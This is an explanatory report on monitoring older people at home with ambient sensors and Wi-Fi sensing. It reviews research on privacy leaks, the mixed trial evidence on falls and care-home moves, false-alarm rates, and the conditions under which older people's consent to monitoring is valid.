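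Julie, a 97-year-old participant, changes her clothes in the bathroom because she worries that the sensors can see her. Singapore Management University points out that they can't. She also has an ordinary camera, which a relative of her god-daughter installed. Subagdja and colleagues report that some participants remained concerned about privacy even without cameras or microphones, and recommend educating and reassuring them. That would help with Julie's fear of being seen, but would not address the objection of someone who doesn't want a record of when she sleeps and goes out.

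The university also describes participants' identities as anonymised, but "coded" would be more accurate. Moon and colleagues give each person a number and keep a separate list that links the numbers to names. They need the list to identify and contact a participant if the system detects no movement for 24 hours when she should be at home.

Deleting the list might not make the records anonymous either. A neighbour who knows that a woman goes to church every Sunday at 9:30 and visits her sister on Wednesdays could probably find her among a few hundred records of front-door openings.

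### Can Wi-Fi identify a person?

Sometimes the signals themselves are enough to recognise someone. Many Wi-Fi devices regularly send the router reports on signal conditions so that it can direct its signal towards them. These reports, called beamforming feedback, are unencrypted and contain information about anyone moving nearby.

For *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) recorded 197 people walking through an area covered by Wi-Fi at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, but technical problems left usable beamforming feedback from only 161 of them. They trained software on some of each person's walks and tested it on other walks by the same people. The software identified the right person 99.5 per cent of the time.

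The researchers checked whether the software was recognising something about the recording session, such as a change in the room, rather than the person. They gave it recordings of the empty room made between participants. It matched these to the person recorded before or after only about 2 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was using people's bodies and movements. It also worked reliably when people carried a backpack or a crate, although it had learned only from their normal walk. Accuracy was slightly lower with a device in the next room.

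But the conditions were favourable:

- Everyone in the test was also in the training data. The software had to choose among 161 known people, and the study could not test how it would handle a stranger.
- Participants walked along a set path and avoided baggy clothes, skirts and heels. Their average age was 23.
- Each person took part for up to an hour, so the result does not show whether the software would recognise them months later.
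- Accuracy collapsed when the researchers trained the software with a device in one position and tested it with a device in another. It was mostly below 5 per cent, and only a little above 25 per cent for the best pair of positions.

An ordinary household would be easier in one respect, since the software might have to distinguish five regular visitors instead of 161 people. It would be harder in other respects because people shuffle in slippers or use walking frames, and several people may move around at once. The study tested none of these conditions. Someone would also need correctly labelled earlier recordings of each person. Even then, the software would only recognise the same person again, and attaching a name would require other information.

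Todt and colleagues call identifying people through Wi-Fi sensing an attack on privacy, but they list nine earlier papers that describe Wi-Fi sensing or identification systems as privacy-preserving. They also told their participants that the recordings were biometric data, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

### What can someone outside find out?

In *Lend Me Your Beam*, presented in 2025, Xiao, Chen and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether someone outside a building can tell if anyone is inside. Their method, LeakyBeam, also uses beamforming feedback. They tested it with eight volunteers and eight router models in three environments, with the receiver outside.

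LeakyBeam detected a person in 82.7 per cent of occupied samples and correctly classified 96.7 per cent of empty ones. When it relied only on larger movements, it detected people in 57.9 per cent of occupied samples, because it missed those who were standing or sitting still. Most of the increase from 57.9 to 82.7 per cent came from adding the much smaller signal changes caused by breathing.

The method still worked through a wall from 20 metres away, but failed at 25 metres, where the receiver could no longer pick up the reports. It did not identify anyone or show which room they were in. It also missed about one in six occupied samples, so a burglar who relied on it could enter an occupied home. A robot vacuum cleaner might make an empty home appear occupied. The researchers propose a defence in which the router scrambles the reports. A carbon dioxide sensor can also indicate whether people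 are in a room.

Ordinary internet use can reveal much more than whether somebody is at home. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (Burgiel, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leipzig University, describes three weeks of wireless recordings made in a five-room flat with the residents' consent. Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026) report the same experiment in a paper with the same main title, so it is not independent confirmation. The contents of the traffic were encrypted, and the researchers relied mainly on when each device was active, how much data it exchanged and how strong its signal was.

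They used this to reconstruct an ordinary weekday, in which the resident worked on a laptop in the office, took breaks in the kitchen or bathroom area, and later watched television and played video games. Over a week, they could also see that the resident was regularly absent on certain mornings.

One evening two guests came to stay, the first arriving at about 21:00 and the second about an hour later. Everyone's phone use dropped at around 2:00, and the guests left shortly before noon. Burgiel concluded that a guest had slept in the living room and the resident in the bedroom. Many people would not want a neighbour to know who slept where in their home, particularly if everyone had slept in the same room.

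However, the evidence for where people slept was the last known position of their phones. On another night, the resident's phone was last detected in the living room, and Burgiel could not tell whether its owner had fallen asleep there or left it behind. The thesis attributes the overnight traffic from the guests' phones to background activity, while Roszeitis and colleagues interpret a burst from one phone at 4:00 as a sign that the guest had woken up. Phones often exchange data while their owners are asleep, so the thesis's explanation is more convincing.

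The experiment had other limits. The receivers were in the living room of the same flat, whereas a real neighbour might face thicker walls and weaker signals. The researchers also made the smart-home devices easier to identify by recording their installation, which a neighbour would rarely be able to do.

The phone revealed more than any of the smart-home devices. The researchers could not tell from the traffic when the light bulbs or sensors were in use, although they cite other work that has done so with more advanced methods. This kind of eavesdropper would probably learn much less about an older person who has a few motion sensors but no smartphone.

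### Three different risks

A record of someone's movements at home can create three separate problems that people often group together as privacy: authorised viewers can learn too much, outsiders can eavesdrop, and people can believe wrong inferences.

Suppose a daughter opens an app to check that her mother is up, and learns that someone stayed the night. She has permission to use the app, and the information is correct. Encryption would not prevent this, because the system is meant to show her the data. The mother's privacy depends on how much detail the app shows her daughter and how long it keeps the data.

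Limiting what the daughter can see would not stop an eavesdropping neighbour, who has no account and has signed no agreement. Removing the care sensors might not stop him either, because LeakyBeam and the Leipzig experiment both used signals from ordinary household devices. Protection against him has to come mostly from the design of those devices and of Wi-Fi.

A wrong inference can do harm even if only authorized people see the record. A son who sees that his father has hardly used the kitchen may conclude that his father isn't eating, when he mostly eats sandwiches in front of the television.

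Medical inferences can be wrong more often than people might expect from their accuracy figures. Suppose software flags 85 per cent of people with mild cognitive impairment and wrongly flags 13 per cent of everyone else, which is roughly how the SINEW model performed on weekly records. Moon and colleagues estimate that 6 to 20 per cent of people aged 60 to 89 have the condition. If 10 per cent of a group of 1,000 have it, the software would flag 85 of the 100 people with the condition and 117 of the 900 without it, so more than half of those flagged would not have it.

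Better sensors and software could reduce these mistakes. They would also give the daughter a more reliable account of who stayed the night.

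## Does monitoring keep older people safer or at home longer?

The usual reason for keeping such a revealing record is safety, but controlled trials have so far not shown that sensors in ordinary homes reduce falls or hospital stays, or delay a move into a care home. One trial in nursing homes found fewer serious falls, but it used cameras and has weaknesses.

### Two large English trials

In 2006 the English health department set up the Whole Systems Demonstrator, a trial of telecare, meaning alarms and sensors in the home that send alerts to a monitoring centre. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reported the results. The trial recruited 2,600 people with social care needs from 217 general practices. Patients at randomly chosen practices got telecare, while those at the other practices continued with their usual care,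 which could include a pendant alarm.

Over 12 months, 46.8 per cent of the telecare group and 49.2 per cent of the comparison group went into hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the same order, 3.1 and 3.2 per cent moved permanently into a care home. So few people moved that the trial could hardly have detected an effect, and its results are consistent with anything from 45 per cent fewer moves to 43 per cent more.

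The trial is also weaker evidence about ambient sensing than its size suggests, because only 22.8 per cent of the telecare group had a fall detector and only 10.3 per cent had security devices, a category that included infrared movement sensors.

The ATTILA trial studied people who were much more likely to move into care. Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, recruited 495 people in England who had dementia or cognitive problems that suggested it. Half were to get every device that seemed suitable after a needs assessment, while the other half could have only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. During the follow-up, 200 people went into care.

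The trial did not establish whether the full package delayed moves into care. People who had it moved into care at 0.75 times the rate of the others, but by chance they had also been better at managing everyday tasks when the trial began, and such people tend to stay at home longer anyway. After adjustment for this difference, the ratio was 0.84 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.12), which is consistent with a worthwhile delay, no effect, or a slightly faster move into care. Almost the same number of people fell with the full package (86) as without it (88).

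Twelve people with the full package went into care because of safety concerns, compared with four in the other group. Wandering was the reason for five people with the full package and 13 in the other group. These numbers are small, but Howard and colleagues suggest that the devices may have made people more aware of dangers. A daughter who gets an alert whenever her father opens the front door at night may decide sooner that he can't live alone.

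People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower. Over two years, the difference was equivalent to losing about 0.1 of a year in full health, or a little over five weeks. Many of the self-ratings were missing, and ratings that other people made on participants' behalf showed no difference.

The devices often didn't match the needs that the assessments had identified, so supporters of telecare can fairly object to the result. But Howard and colleagues say the mismatch reflected normal practice in English social care, so a council buying the same service would probably have had the same problem.

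### Newer trials in people's homes

Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025), in *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds living*, tested a more integrated system in and around Berlin. Participants got eight motion sensors, an emergency base station and a fall-detecting necklace. A social service checked their data every day. The researchers compared 180 participants with 708 similar people from health insurance records.

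After a year, the two groups had similar numbers of emergency contacts and similar healthcare costs. The group with the system had hospital stays at 1.23 times the comparison group's rate, though this could be chance. Staff recorded only 14 alarms after seeing something irregular on the monitoring dashboard, and none had any consequences. The study was not randomised and took place during the pandemic. The supplier has since stopped selling the system.

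In *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2025) report an Australian trial that randomly assigned 195 older people to either their usual care or the same care plus ambient sensors much like those in Camden's pilot. Care providers aimed to check the data every weekday and get in touch when someone's activity looked unusual for two days running.

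At six months, the monitored group scored 0.045 points higher on a quality-of-life measure that includes safety and dignity. The scale runs from −0.17 to 1, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.08. By 12 months the difference had shrunk to 0.031 and was no longer statistically significant. The trial found no difference in general health, everyday abilities or depression at either point.

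Lu and colleagues think the pandemic may have hidden a lasting benefit. That is possible, but the six-month result is also uncertain. It only just reached statistical significance, and the analysis left out the third of participants who had dropped out or answered the questionnaires at the wrong time.

*The impact of patient-facing digital health interventions on patient safety outcomes* combines earlier meta-analyses and reports a more favourable figure, an 18 per cent lower risk of falls with digital health programmes. However, its evidence on falls mixes exercise programmes with telehealth and smart-home systems, so exercise may account for much of the benefit.

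### Detecting a fall and preventing one

A fall detector can shorten the wait for help after someone falls, but preventing the fall requires an earlier warning, such as an alert that an unsteady person is getting out of bed.

Such warnings should have a good chance of working in hospitals, where a nurse is usually nearby. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 randomised trials of alarms meant to stop hospital patients falling, such as those that sound when someone leaves a bed or chair. The fall rate with alarms was 0.93 times the rate without them (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.04), and the rate of falls with injuries was the same. Even if the small difference in falls is real, alarms would prevent only about two falls a year on a full 30-bed ward.

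Studies without randomisation gave much better results, probably partly because researchers could choose when to stop counting. Haines and colleagues found that the last months of data were often unusually good in studies that had not registered their plans in advance, which suggests that some researchers stopped after a lucky run. The review cites simulations in which freedom to choose the start and end dates raised the risk of a false positive from 5 to 27 per cent. Suppliers' success stories often compare one site before and after installation, so there is good reason to distrust them too.

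The best result for monitoring comes from three French nursing homes. In *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*, Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues (2025) randomised 213 residents to have a camera system in their rooms at night or no such system. When the system detected a fall, it alerted staff. If the cause was unclear, a committee could let a doctor watch the recording and change the resident's care, which could plausibly prevent further falls.

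Monitored residents had an average of 0.24 serious falls a year, compared with 0.49 for the others. About 20 per cent of the monitored group and 33 per cent of the comparison group had at least one. The researchers calculated these percentages from everyone randomised, but the people who fell apparently all came from the 164 who completed the year. Among those 164, the figures are about 29 and 40 per cent, a difference that could well be due to chance. Staff also knew who had a camera, which may have affected how they reported falls.

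Radar has shown promise in a Swiss hospital ward for people with delirium, a state of sudden confusion. Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues compared a pressure mat on the floor with a radar that warns when patients are leaving their beds (*Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, 2026). There were 12 bed-exit falls in 1,046 patient days with radar and 17 in 753 with the mat. Nurses also spent less time responding with radar, typically 16 minutes per patient a day instead of 23.

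The study was small, had no group without an alarm, and assigned patients to the radar or the mat according to which room was free. The ward had also helped the manufacturer develop the radar. The researchers say patients may stumble over the mat, so some of the difference could be due to harm from the mat rather than benefit from the radar.

The evidence from hospitals and care homes remains inconsistent. A review of 20 fall-detection studies, *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025), found that the systems improved surveillance but did not consistently reduce falls or injuries.

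### How much testing happens outside laboratories?

*The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found only 13 studies of fall technology for people with dementia. Six of them tested the technology only on healthy adults, who acted out falls or the movements of someone with dementia. Three of those six reported 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. But healthy adults who know they are about to fall do so differently from someone with dementia whose reflexes are slow.

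Five of the studies used cameras, radar or other ambient sensors outside a laboratory, all in hospitals or care facilities rather than ordinary homes. In one, radar in a Turkish nursing home detected the only fall among the 13 residents who had it. Staff discovered two falls in the comparison group only afterwards, an example of the problem that radar is meant to solve.

The review's most impressive result is a 48 per cent drop in night-time falls in a British dementia service that used Oxehealth, a camera system. That study looked back at existing records and did not report how many patients it covered. Khanna and colleagues found no randomised trials large enough to show whether any of these technologies improve health.

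Sensing research on dementia more generally has a similar gap. Of the 48 studies that Kadem and colleagues reviewed, 29 were about developing and validating technology and 19 were about users' experiences and putting systems into practice.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because falls are rare, even a good fall detector can give more false alarms than real ones, as can happen with screening for cognitive impairment. For example, if a person falls twice a year and the detector catches 95 per cent of falls but gives one false alarm a month, about 12 of its 14 alarms a year will be false.

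- Real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a year
- False alarms: 12 a year
- Share of alarms that are real: 1.9 / 13.9, or about 14 per cent

Only about one alarm in seven signals a real fall, although the detector gives no false alarm on about 97 per cent of days without a fall. One variation on this calculation instead assumes the average fall rate in 1,700 English care homes, about 1.25 falls per resident a year (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026, *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection*).

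| Assumption changed | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 12 | 14% |
| Detector catches every fall | 2.0 | 12 | 14% |
| Half as many false alarms | 1.9 | 6 | 24% |
| One false alarm a week | 1.9 | 52 | 4% |
| Average care-home fall rate | 1.2 | 12 | 9% |

Catching the last 5 per cent of falls barely changes the share of alarms that are real falls, while halving the false alarms nearly doubles it. Suppliers that advertise only the percentage of falls detected therefore leave out what responders will notice most, which is how many of the alarms are false.

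The Berlin system did much worse than the example. Of its 1,897 alarms, half were accidental and 22 were emergencies where someone needed help. The alarms include test calls and routine messages, but even without those, only about 2 per cent were emergencies.

Under the original assumptions, a service with 1,000 homes would get about 38 alarms a day, five of them real. Sending an ambulance to all 38 would be wasteful, so operators usually try to check first, but checking uses up some of the time that the sensor saved. In Grandma Li's case in Wuxi, 16 minutes passed between the alert and confirmation that she had fallen.

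False alarms also make staff less willing to believe real ones, which is called alarm fatigue. Sawadogo and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of French nursing-home staff in which 76 per cent would not buy the camera system for a relative and only 12 per cent said it supported their work. They attribute these results to alerts that sounded when nobody had fallen.

### Long waits, scarce staff and worried families

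The best argument for monitoring is that people can lie on the floor for hours after a fall. One in eight older people who fall report lying there for more than an hour, according to *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall*. Most have only minor injuries but can't get up. They may become dehydrated or dangerously cold, or develop pneumonia or skin damage.

Sawadogo and colleagues cite research linking more than an hour on the floor after a fall to 50 per cent higher mortality over the next six months. Some of that increase is probably because frail people are less able to get up, so finding them sooner would not remove all of the extra risk. Still, a working fall detector very likely helps someone who lives alone, falls often and can't use a pendant alarm.

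None of these trials measured whether monitoring shortens the time people spend on the floor after a fall. The French researchers removed "more than an hour on the ground" from their definition of a serious fall because nobody could tell how long unmonitored residents had been lying there. A home trial could measure this by putting sensors in both groups' homes and sending alerts for only one group, but the other group's sensors would then record people lying on the floor without alerting anyone.

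Staff shortages are also a problem. Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) report in *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* that the number of potential carers for each person aged 80 or over in the United States is projected to fall from seven in 2010 to three in 2050. But monitoring also creates work. Their system, which looked for gradual changes in health rather than emergencies, sent 4,719 alerts from 48 homes, mostly over six months. Participants replied to fewer than one in ten. Health workers and nurses dealt with 3,698 alerts, contacted participants 1,060 times and made 72 clinical interventions. Some of those interventions may have prevented serious illness, but the study had no comparison group to test this. The Swiss radar did save nurses' time, but only compared with another alarm.

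These trials give even less support to the claim that monitoring relieves families. None showed that relatives were under less strain, and some of the ATTILA participants and their carers found the technology disruptive. Brett Burnell's app may well reassure him about his father in Medway, but it could also worry him needlessly if the battery in the fridge sensor runs out.

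## Do older people agree to be monitored, and what makes their consent valid?

Relatives tend to like home sensors more than the people who would have to live with them do. *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) is based on interviews with 18 American women who received home-delivered meals, and with ten of their adult children. The women were 77 on average, lived alone and had several chronic conditions. The meals service did not invite anyone who seemed to have dementia. The researchers interviewed mothers and children separately.

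The interviewer described location tracking, activity sensors in the home and a web camera that runs 24 hours a day. She asked first about a fictional woman named Theresa and then about the mother herself. In the ten pairs, these were the numbers open to using each technology, now or in the future:

| Technology | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| In-home sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
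| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten pairs are far too few to give reliable percentages, but whenever a mother and child disagreed about a technology, the child viewed it more favourably.

All ten children also thought their mothers would not understand the basic function of the devices, but every mother could explain in her own words what each one collected, who would receive the information and how they would see it. Seven children didn't think it was important for their mother to understand fully. One daughter, discussing how much to explain about a camera, said "the less, the better". Nine of the children were confident they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring.

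Some adult children knew their mothers less well than they thought. One mother said that sensors would make Theresa feel as if the Gestapo were checking on her, and she did not want them herself. Her daughter said her mother "wouldn't mind any of it". Three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect their mother's privacy, but all three mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy.

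The mothers were concerned about the privacy of specific things, such as how often they went to the bathroom and who came to visit. One said that a camera would make her afraid to take food she wasn't supposed to have from the fridge. Most had some concern about the privacy of romantic relationships. One woman, who disapproved of sensors and said at the end of the interview that she was in love herself, pointed out that an older woman might love another woman and that her family might not like it.

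None of the women had lived with the devices, and people may feel differently once they have.

### People who have lived with sensors

*I had eyes on me to help me* (Oh, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 people with mild cognitive impairment who lived alone in senior housing in Philadelphia. Each had lived for a year with a depth sensor in the living room, which used infrared light to measure how they walked and showed them as silhouettes. Most were positive about the sensor, and most said they hardly noticed it. Several compared it to a safety net or a security blanket.

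Many worried at first that someone would see them undressed. Some felt reassured when they learned that the sensor produced only silhouettes, while others made sure they were dressed before entering the room. One man saw the benefits but said the sensor "steps on your privacy a little".

For *Early experiences and views of older adults living with sensing technology* (2025), Farič, Contreras and colleagues interviewed 14 people in 12 households in Edinburgh before and after installing sensors. Early worries about complexity faded once participants found how little they had to do. Concerns about privacy don't always fade. Berridge and Wetle cite an earlier study of home monitoring in which 60 per cent of users had concerns about privacy or security, and these concerns had increased after a year.

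People's views also depend on their health. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (2025) reports surveys and group discussions with 112 people aged 50 or over in the New York area. The odds that they would accept as many sensors as necessary were 2.2 times as high when they imagined being ill as when they were asked in general. About 80 per cent would regularly share the data with a health professional and 71 per cent with family, but fewer than 60 per cent with a monitoring company.

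In the discussions, participants worried that if their children knew too much, the children would "have the talk" with them about leaving home. They also didn't want relatives to know when they were "entertaining". They reacted so badly to any picture of the body, including one from a depth sensor, that the engineers switched to a radio sensor that produces no images. The people in Philadelphia mostly accepted a depth sensor, but they had all volunteered to have one.

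People with dementia can have clear opinions too. For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia in Germany, nearly all at an early stage, and 15 family caregivers. They used short comic strips to explain three devices to the people with dementia. Interviewees generally saw the GPS bracelet as useful, but many rejected permanent tracking with it. Some people with dementia would accept less safety in return for privacy, while some caregivers would restrict privacy to increase safety. One man with dementia predicted that someone who kept going to a lake after being told not to would be reproached because of the tracker. The interviews did not cover motion sensors or radar, so they are better evidence that people with dementia can take part in such decisions than of what they would decide about home sensors.

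### Why volunteers may be more accepting

People who strongly object to a sensor in their living room are unlikely to join a study that installs one, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed people who distrusted the device. They also interviewed only people who completed the year. Nine others had withdrawn, though apparently for technical or personal reasons. A member of the research team did the interviews, which may have discouraged criticism.

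Studies that rely on volunteers could greatly overstate how many older people accept monitoring. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 older people volunteer for a sensor study and 90 per cent of them are happy with the system. If only 40 per cent of the other 800 would be happy with it, the figure for the whole group is (180 + 320) / 1,000, or 50 per cent. The study's figure would be correct for its volunteers, but a council would be badly wrong to expect the same reaction from all its older residents. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

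Volunteers may also have reasons for accepting sensors that most people don't share. *“A Question of Trust” and “a Leap of Faith”* (Kennedy, Huxtable and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with seven households from SPHERE, a University of Bristol project that put cameras, wearables and ambient sensors in people's homes. Five of the households had links to the university. All the adults said they wanted to support research for the public good, and they trusted the team. A woman whose son has ordered a system online has no research team to trust, and her data may not benefit the public.

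Interviews about hypothetical sensors can mislead in the other direction, because people may think of the worst things a sensor could reveal and have no experience of feeling safer with one. Together, the two kinds of study suggest that many older people can live comfortably with sensors they have chosen, and that a substantial number would rather not have them. Neither kind shows whether a particular person agrees, so somebody has to ask that person.

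### Does she know what she is agreeing to?

Home sensing makes it harder for consent to be informed, specific, free and open to withdrawal.

Berridge and Wetle set a fairly low standard for understanding. A woman could meet it by explaining what a motion sensor collects and who receives the data, without realising that the data might show that a guest had stayed the night. Some of the mothers worked this out for themselves, but a supplier shouldn't rely on that. Before agreeing, a person needs to know what others could infer from the record, how long they will keep it and what happens after an alert.

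She also needs an honest account of the benefits. If a salesperson tells her that sensors will keep her out of a care home, she may agree because of a benefit that the trials have not shown.

Researchers have paid little attention to what users know about the systems that monitor them. *User Perception of Smart Home Surveillance Among Adults*, a review of research on people aged 50 and over, found 15 relevant studies, but only four explored whether users knew why the system was collecting their data.

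Written information may not be enough. The Bristol participants were satisfied with the consent process, but they had trouble remembering what they had read, and some of it seemed abstract until the equipment was in their homes. In Philadelphia, one woman thought her sensor might stop working because she couldn't pay her phone bill, although the sensor used the internet.

A demonstration can help. Several people in Philadelphia felt reassured when researchers showed them the silhouettes on a screen, but this mainly showed them whether anyone could see them undressed. They would learn much more about what they were agreeing to share by looking at a sample week of someone else's location record, displayed exactly as a relative would see it.

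### What happens when the software changes?

Suppose a woman agrees to sensors that detect falls. A year later, the box on her wall looks the same, but software updates have begun using its signals to score her sleep and check for signs of cognitive decline. She never agreed to let the company find out whether she might have dementia. Using data for a new purpose without the person's consent is called function creep.

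Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, describe the same problem with video doorbells and cameras. The threats they list include new features that introduce continuous recording or facial recognition without renewed consent. A camera owner might notice names appearing next to faces, but an older person who never opens the app would have no way of noticing a new score calculated from her bathroom visits.

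One response is to ask at the start for broad consent that covers any later uses. Kennedy and colleagues point out that research projects sometimes need this because nobody can list every future use of the data. An ethics committee usually reviews what the researchers do. Customers of a commercial product learn almost nothing about how their data will be used from a phrase such as "to improve our services".

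If companies asked for consent to every update, most people would soon stop reading the requests. A reasonable compromise would be to ask again only when an update reveals a new kind of information or gives someone new access to information. For example, a company could make its fall detector more reliable without asking again, but it should leave a new memory score switched off until the person agrees.

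### Can consent be free when the alternative is a care home?

*Navigating Autonomy and Privacy in Emerging AgeTech*, the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of a roundtable on technology for older people, describes a trade-off in which they accept continuous monitoring to live independently at home for longer. Someone who dreads moving into a care home may feel she has no real choice about being monitored.

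Whether an older woman consents freely to sensors depends partly on what would happen if she refused. If a council threatens to stop the daily visits she is entitled to unless she accepts sensors, her consent is not free, because the council is using something that is already hers to get her agreement. But if she can no longer live safely at home with the help available, and sensors would make it safe enough, the offer gives her an option she did not have before. She may dread moving to a care home just as much in both cases, but in the second nobody is using that fear to force her to agree.

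A son who tells his mother that she must accept monitoring or move into a care home may be right, or he may be exaggerating to get his way, and she may not be able to tell which. Someone other than the son should check whether more visits, a pendant alarm or a bed downstairs would also let her stay at home. If so, she has been choosing without knowing all her options.

An older person's consent can also be less free if they feel that refusing would be ungrateful. One mother in Berridge and Wetle's study was unsure about location tracking, then said that perhaps she should feel appreciated because her children were so concerned about her.

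Consent to monitoring isn't necessarily invalid because the alternatives are bad. Patients agree to major surgery because they would otherwise die, and we don't normally call their consent invalid. If bad alternatives always made consent invalid, the people with the fewest options would lose the right to choose between them. A woman who values living in her own home more than the privacy of her sleep record may be making a sensible decision. She may also want her daughter to stop worrying, which is a reason of her own and not necessarily a sign of pressure.

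Some people would welcome much more monitoring than others. In a 2023 interview with UW News, Berridge recalled speaking on the same day to the woman who mentioned the Gestapo and to another who had no support network and wished someone cared enough to watch her on camera. A rule that treated the second woman's agreement as suspect would be patronising, although her comment also suggests that she wanted company most.

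Berridge and Wetle object to treating monitoring as a trade of privacy for independence, because the women they interviewed saw the two as connected. If a woman stops inviting a friend to stay or eating what she likes because her son might find out, she has lost some of the independence she accepted the sensors to keep. She can still freely choose monitoring, but staying at home under observation may be worth less to her than staying at home as she does now, and she should be able to take that into account.

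Consent to monitoring differs from consent to surgery because monitoring continues while the person's health and relationships change, and while the software changes. An agreement that suited a woman after a fall in March may not suit her in September, when she has recovered and has a new partner.

Accepting monitoring to stay at home can be an autonomous choice, provided that the older person is told honestly about the alternatives and can set limits or change their mind.

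### How can she change her mind?

Camden council removes its sensors if a resident withdraws consent, but a resident who has forgotten about the sensors can hardly decide to withdraw consent. Suppliers and researchers often treat such forgetting as an advantage, and many of the people in Philadelphia forgot about their sensors.

People who forget why they agreed to monitoring may also become anxious about being watched, and may disable or destroy the equipment, according to a warning quoted in *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a review of qualitative studies. Unplugging a sensor may be the clearest refusal a person can manage, but the software will probably report it as a fault, and someone will plug the sensor back in.

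Not having access to the account can also make it hard for an older person to withdraw consent. If a daughter bought the system and has the only password, her mother cannot see the record, change the settings or delete anything. She has to ask her daughter, who wanted the monitoring, to end it. The Future of Privacy Forum's roundtable called for more work on controls that older people and caregivers can share.

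A relative with the password can also protect someone's privacy. In *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care*, Buhr (2025) argues that privacy still matters to people with dementia as they become less able to make decisions alone, and that close relationships can help them keep it. For example, a daughter might turn off the bedroom sensor and refuse to give her brother access, but her mother would still depend on her to do so. The study is based on interviews that probably overlap with Löbe and Petersen's.

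Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether someone has agreed to be monitored. Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, reports an informal survey of 42 people who investigate the abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults in Washington State. More than half had seen sensors that showed where someone was in a home or what they were doing, or believed such sensors were present. Of the 41 who answered a question about their concerns, 25 had been unsure whether a person had consented to a device or even been consulted. Only one reported that someone had objected. This may be because nearly everyone was content, or because few people knew what the devices did or felt able to complain.

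Withdrawing consent should not leave a person without care. If the sensors have replaced a morning visit, she needs to know before she turns them off that she can have the visit back or get some other help. Otherwise she is not really free to withdraw. If she can no longer weigh the decision at all, not objecting does not count as consent.

### Partners, visitors and neighbours

Bystanders may want a say too. In Philadelphia, friends and relatives asked participants whether the device was recording them. One participant answered, "it ain't paying you no attention". That reassurance was not very reliable, since the sensor could detect other people. One woman's grandson set off several fall notifications by jumping in front of it.

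A partner has the strongest claim to a say, because he lives with the sensors too. One spouse cannot consent for both. SPHERE required everyone in a household to agree, with parents consenting for young children. That rule is sensible for research, but in ordinary care it would let a husband veto a fall detector that his wife badly needs. Putting the sensor only in rooms she uses alone might solve the problem, but many couples don't have such rooms.

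It is harder to get consent from visitors. Participants in the New York discussions did not want the system to monitor young children, and wanted to be able to turn it off to protect grandchildren and house guests. A formal consent procedure would be absurd for a neighbour who drops in for ten minutes. A notice by the door would tell her about the sensors, but by then she may feel that leaving would be rude. A guest who stays for a week reveals much more and has a better claim to a proper explanation. A care worker also has a better claim, since she cannot easily refuse to enter the home.

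Companies mostly leave bystanders' privacy to their customers. Liu and colleagues examined the privacy policies of 20 brands of video doorbells and smart cameras. Some policies mentioned bystanders, but mainly in disclaimers that made the device's owner responsible for them. The researchers also describe a 2021 British case in which a court sided with a woman whose neighbour's cameras had captured images and sound from her property. The devices could pick up sound from as far as 20 metres away.

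That neighbour could see the cameras, but people are much less likely to recognise a small white box as a radar, or to know that a Wi-Fi router can detect them through a wall. Some may also misidentify a device they can see. Two of the women in Philadelphia deliberately let neighbours believe that the depth sensor was a security camera.

*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) recommends guest modes that ask visitors to opt in and display the active privacy settings to everyone present. It also suggests letting owners suspend data collection during visits. These proposals still need testing in homes. Guest mode could also compromise the resident's own privacy, because if the app shows that it was on from nine in the evening until eight in the morning, her children will know that she had a guest. It would be better if the software didn't show relatives when guest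 mode was used, or showed it as it would any other pause.

For passing visitors, the practical answer is often to collect less data about them, because a law that permits monitoring without their consent does not mean they have agreed to it.

### Talking about it before anyone buys a sensor

Families often avoid talking about monitoring. Berridge and a team at the University of Washington developed Let's Talk Tech, a web tool for people with memory problems and the relatives or friends who support them. Each pair uses it together, without a professional. It explains location tracking, home activity sensors, web cameras and artificial companions, prompts them to discuss each one, and records what the person with memory problems would want.

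In a pilot, 29 pairs, each made up of a person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner, completed the tool. According to Berridge, the care partners' knowledge of what the other person wanted improved by 30.5 per cent, and they felt better prepared to make decisions. They also reported a better understanding of all four kinds of technology, while the people with Alzheimer's reported improvement for only two. Many pairs found the conversation difficult, but all said that any discomfort had been worth it.

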